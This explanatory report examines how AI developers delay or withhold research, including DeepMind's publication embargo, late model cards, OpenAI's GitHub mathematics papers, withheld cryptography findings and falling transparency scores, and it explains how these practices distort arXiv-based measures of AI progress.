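In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources included seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, referring to Google's work introducing the transformer, said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

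The account comes from unnamed staff, and it doesn't show how many papers DeepMind treats as strategic. But even a strict embargo would be hard to see in a count of papers. Suppose a company posts 20 papers a month, then starts holding back five of each month's papers for six months. Its monthly count falls to 15 until the first delayed papers come out, then returns to 20, although a quarter of the papers now appear six months late.

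Holding a paper back for six months can also change which company seems to have been first, because a competitor can post the same idea in the meantime and get the earlier arXiv date. Only 130 days passed between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and the release of DeepSeek-R1.

Developers write system cards to describe a model or product to the people who will use or regulate it. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), the cards cover the system's intended use, test results and known weaknesses, and Microsoft publishes similar documents called Transparency Notes. System cards are therefore better evidence of what a system could do at a given date than of how its developer built it.

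Model cards can also appear weeks after the model, so an analyst who dates a model by its card will sometimes date it too late. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google still hadn't published the promised card a week after calling it "forthcoming". OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the Gemini delay, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

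### Results published away from arXiv

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers on GitHub. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model wrote them all. The release equals about 9% of the mathematics papers arXiv received in September, excluding those with a computer science label. arXiv's counts include these papers only if someone also posts them there.

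Adding OpenAI's 722 papers to the count would also distort it, because one company would have raised the mathematics total by 9% in a single day. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups of results. Counting groups instead of papers would make the release about half as large.

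The release may also reduce later counts. *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026) reports that some mathematicians complained that OpenAI had published results they were working on, and that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, expected some to end projects early. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI warned that companies' closed models could create a two-track field, with corporate laboratories ahead of everyone else.

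Anthropic published some cryptography results and withheld others within five months. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. According to 凤凰网's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026), Anthropic released four papers on 30 November reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many quantum-resistant schemes.

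Five days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on its website. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

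Anthropic kept publishing on cryptography while it withheld its more dangerous results, so an analyst watching for a sudden stop in publication would have missed them. The early hints came from public statements. 凤凰网 reports that on 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard reliably that AI laboratories had made a major advance in breaking codes. Four days later, an Anthropic engineer announced a group of 21 cryptographers to advise on how to disclose such findings.

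A new capability might not even have a public release date. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a November 2026 Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that and didn't disclose the results, outsiders would have no paper or product release from which to date the capability.

### Measuring how much companies disclose

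The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public, such as a model's size, its training data and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

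Much of the fall in the average comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop. The researchers also made several of the questions stricter.

Some of the decline is real, though. Wan and colleagues found that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported the computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies the researchers contacted that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

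In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the most relevant questions for someone monitoring research are about the model itself, including its size and architecture. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on these questions. The total score is a poor guide to whether a company publishes its methods, because it also covers things like energy use and the treatment of data workers. DeepSeek scored only 32, although it had published the training method for R1, which Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) identifies as the model assessed.

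Outside evaluators can fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what those evaluators publish because the companies worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

### How one open report can start a wave of papers

Not every developer is becoming more secretive. IBM scored 95 on the index, the highest score in any of the index's three editions, and the five developers that let anyone download their models outscored the other eight in every area. Outside researchers also tend to imitate methods that developers withhold, and some were already working on o1-style reasoning before DeepSeek published its paper on R1.

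R1's published method made that work much easier to join, and a wave of papers followed within weeks. These papers date the disclosure of a method, and the discovery may have come much earlier. The full delay has three parts:

discovery to takeoff = (discovery to demonstration) + (demonstration to published method) + (published method to takeoff)

For reasoning models, the middle part of the delay was 130 days, from o1 to R1. The first part is unknown because OpenAI didn't say when it found that its method worked. Suppose a company took ten months to turn a discovery into a product, a competitor published a similar method four months later, and the number of papers on the topic rose sharply three months after that. An analyst who measured from the competitor's paper would report a delay of three months instead of 17.

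A reproduction also doesn't prove that the original developer used the same method. CSET reported soon after o1's release that observers thought OpenAI had trained it on step-by-step examples written by people. DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could produce a comparable model, but o1 may have used either method or both. One famous success also doesn't show how often outsiders recover a withheld method, because analysts are least likely to hear about the cases in which nobody does.

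### What to record

Anyone tracking AI research through arXiv paper counts also needs a separate list with one entry for each major model or result, drawn from technical reports, system cards and blog posts. Adding these documents to the paper count would be a mistake, partly because some are already in it. GPT-4's system card, for example, is part of its arXiv report.

| Result | First shown | Where | Method disclosed at the time |
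|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Report on arXiv | No |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Blog post and system card | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Downloadable model and paper | Yes |
| 722 mathematics papers | 6 October 2026 | GitHub | Proofs only, with the model unreleased |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | 5 December 2026 | Joint statement | No |

Each entry should have separate dates for the first demonstration, the system card, the developer's own account of the method and the first workable account from anyone else. If a date is unknown, it is better to leave it blank than to use the date of the nearest paper. It also helps to record what each document discloses, such as model size, data, computing power and training method, so that a report like GPT-4's isn't mistaken for a full description.

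When a company suddenly stops posting papers on a promising topic, the reason is hard to determine. The company may have found something valuable, but the idea may also have failed, the researchers may have changed jobs, or the topic may have a new name. Suppose companies are withholding work on 5 of 100 promising topics and have stopped posting on all five. If posting also stops on 30 of the other 95 for ordinary reasons, companies are withholding work on only 5 of the 35 topics where posting stopped, or 14%.

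Comparing a company's researchers with everyone else can help explain why the company posts fewer papers on a topic. Suppose its researchers go from 40 papers a year to 10, while other researchers go from 400 to 420. The total falls by only about 2%, but the company's output has dropped by three-quarters. If the same people are still at the company and still post on other subjects, the company is more likely to be withholding work. If outside researchers have also stopped posting on the topic, researchers have probably exhausted it or solved the problem.
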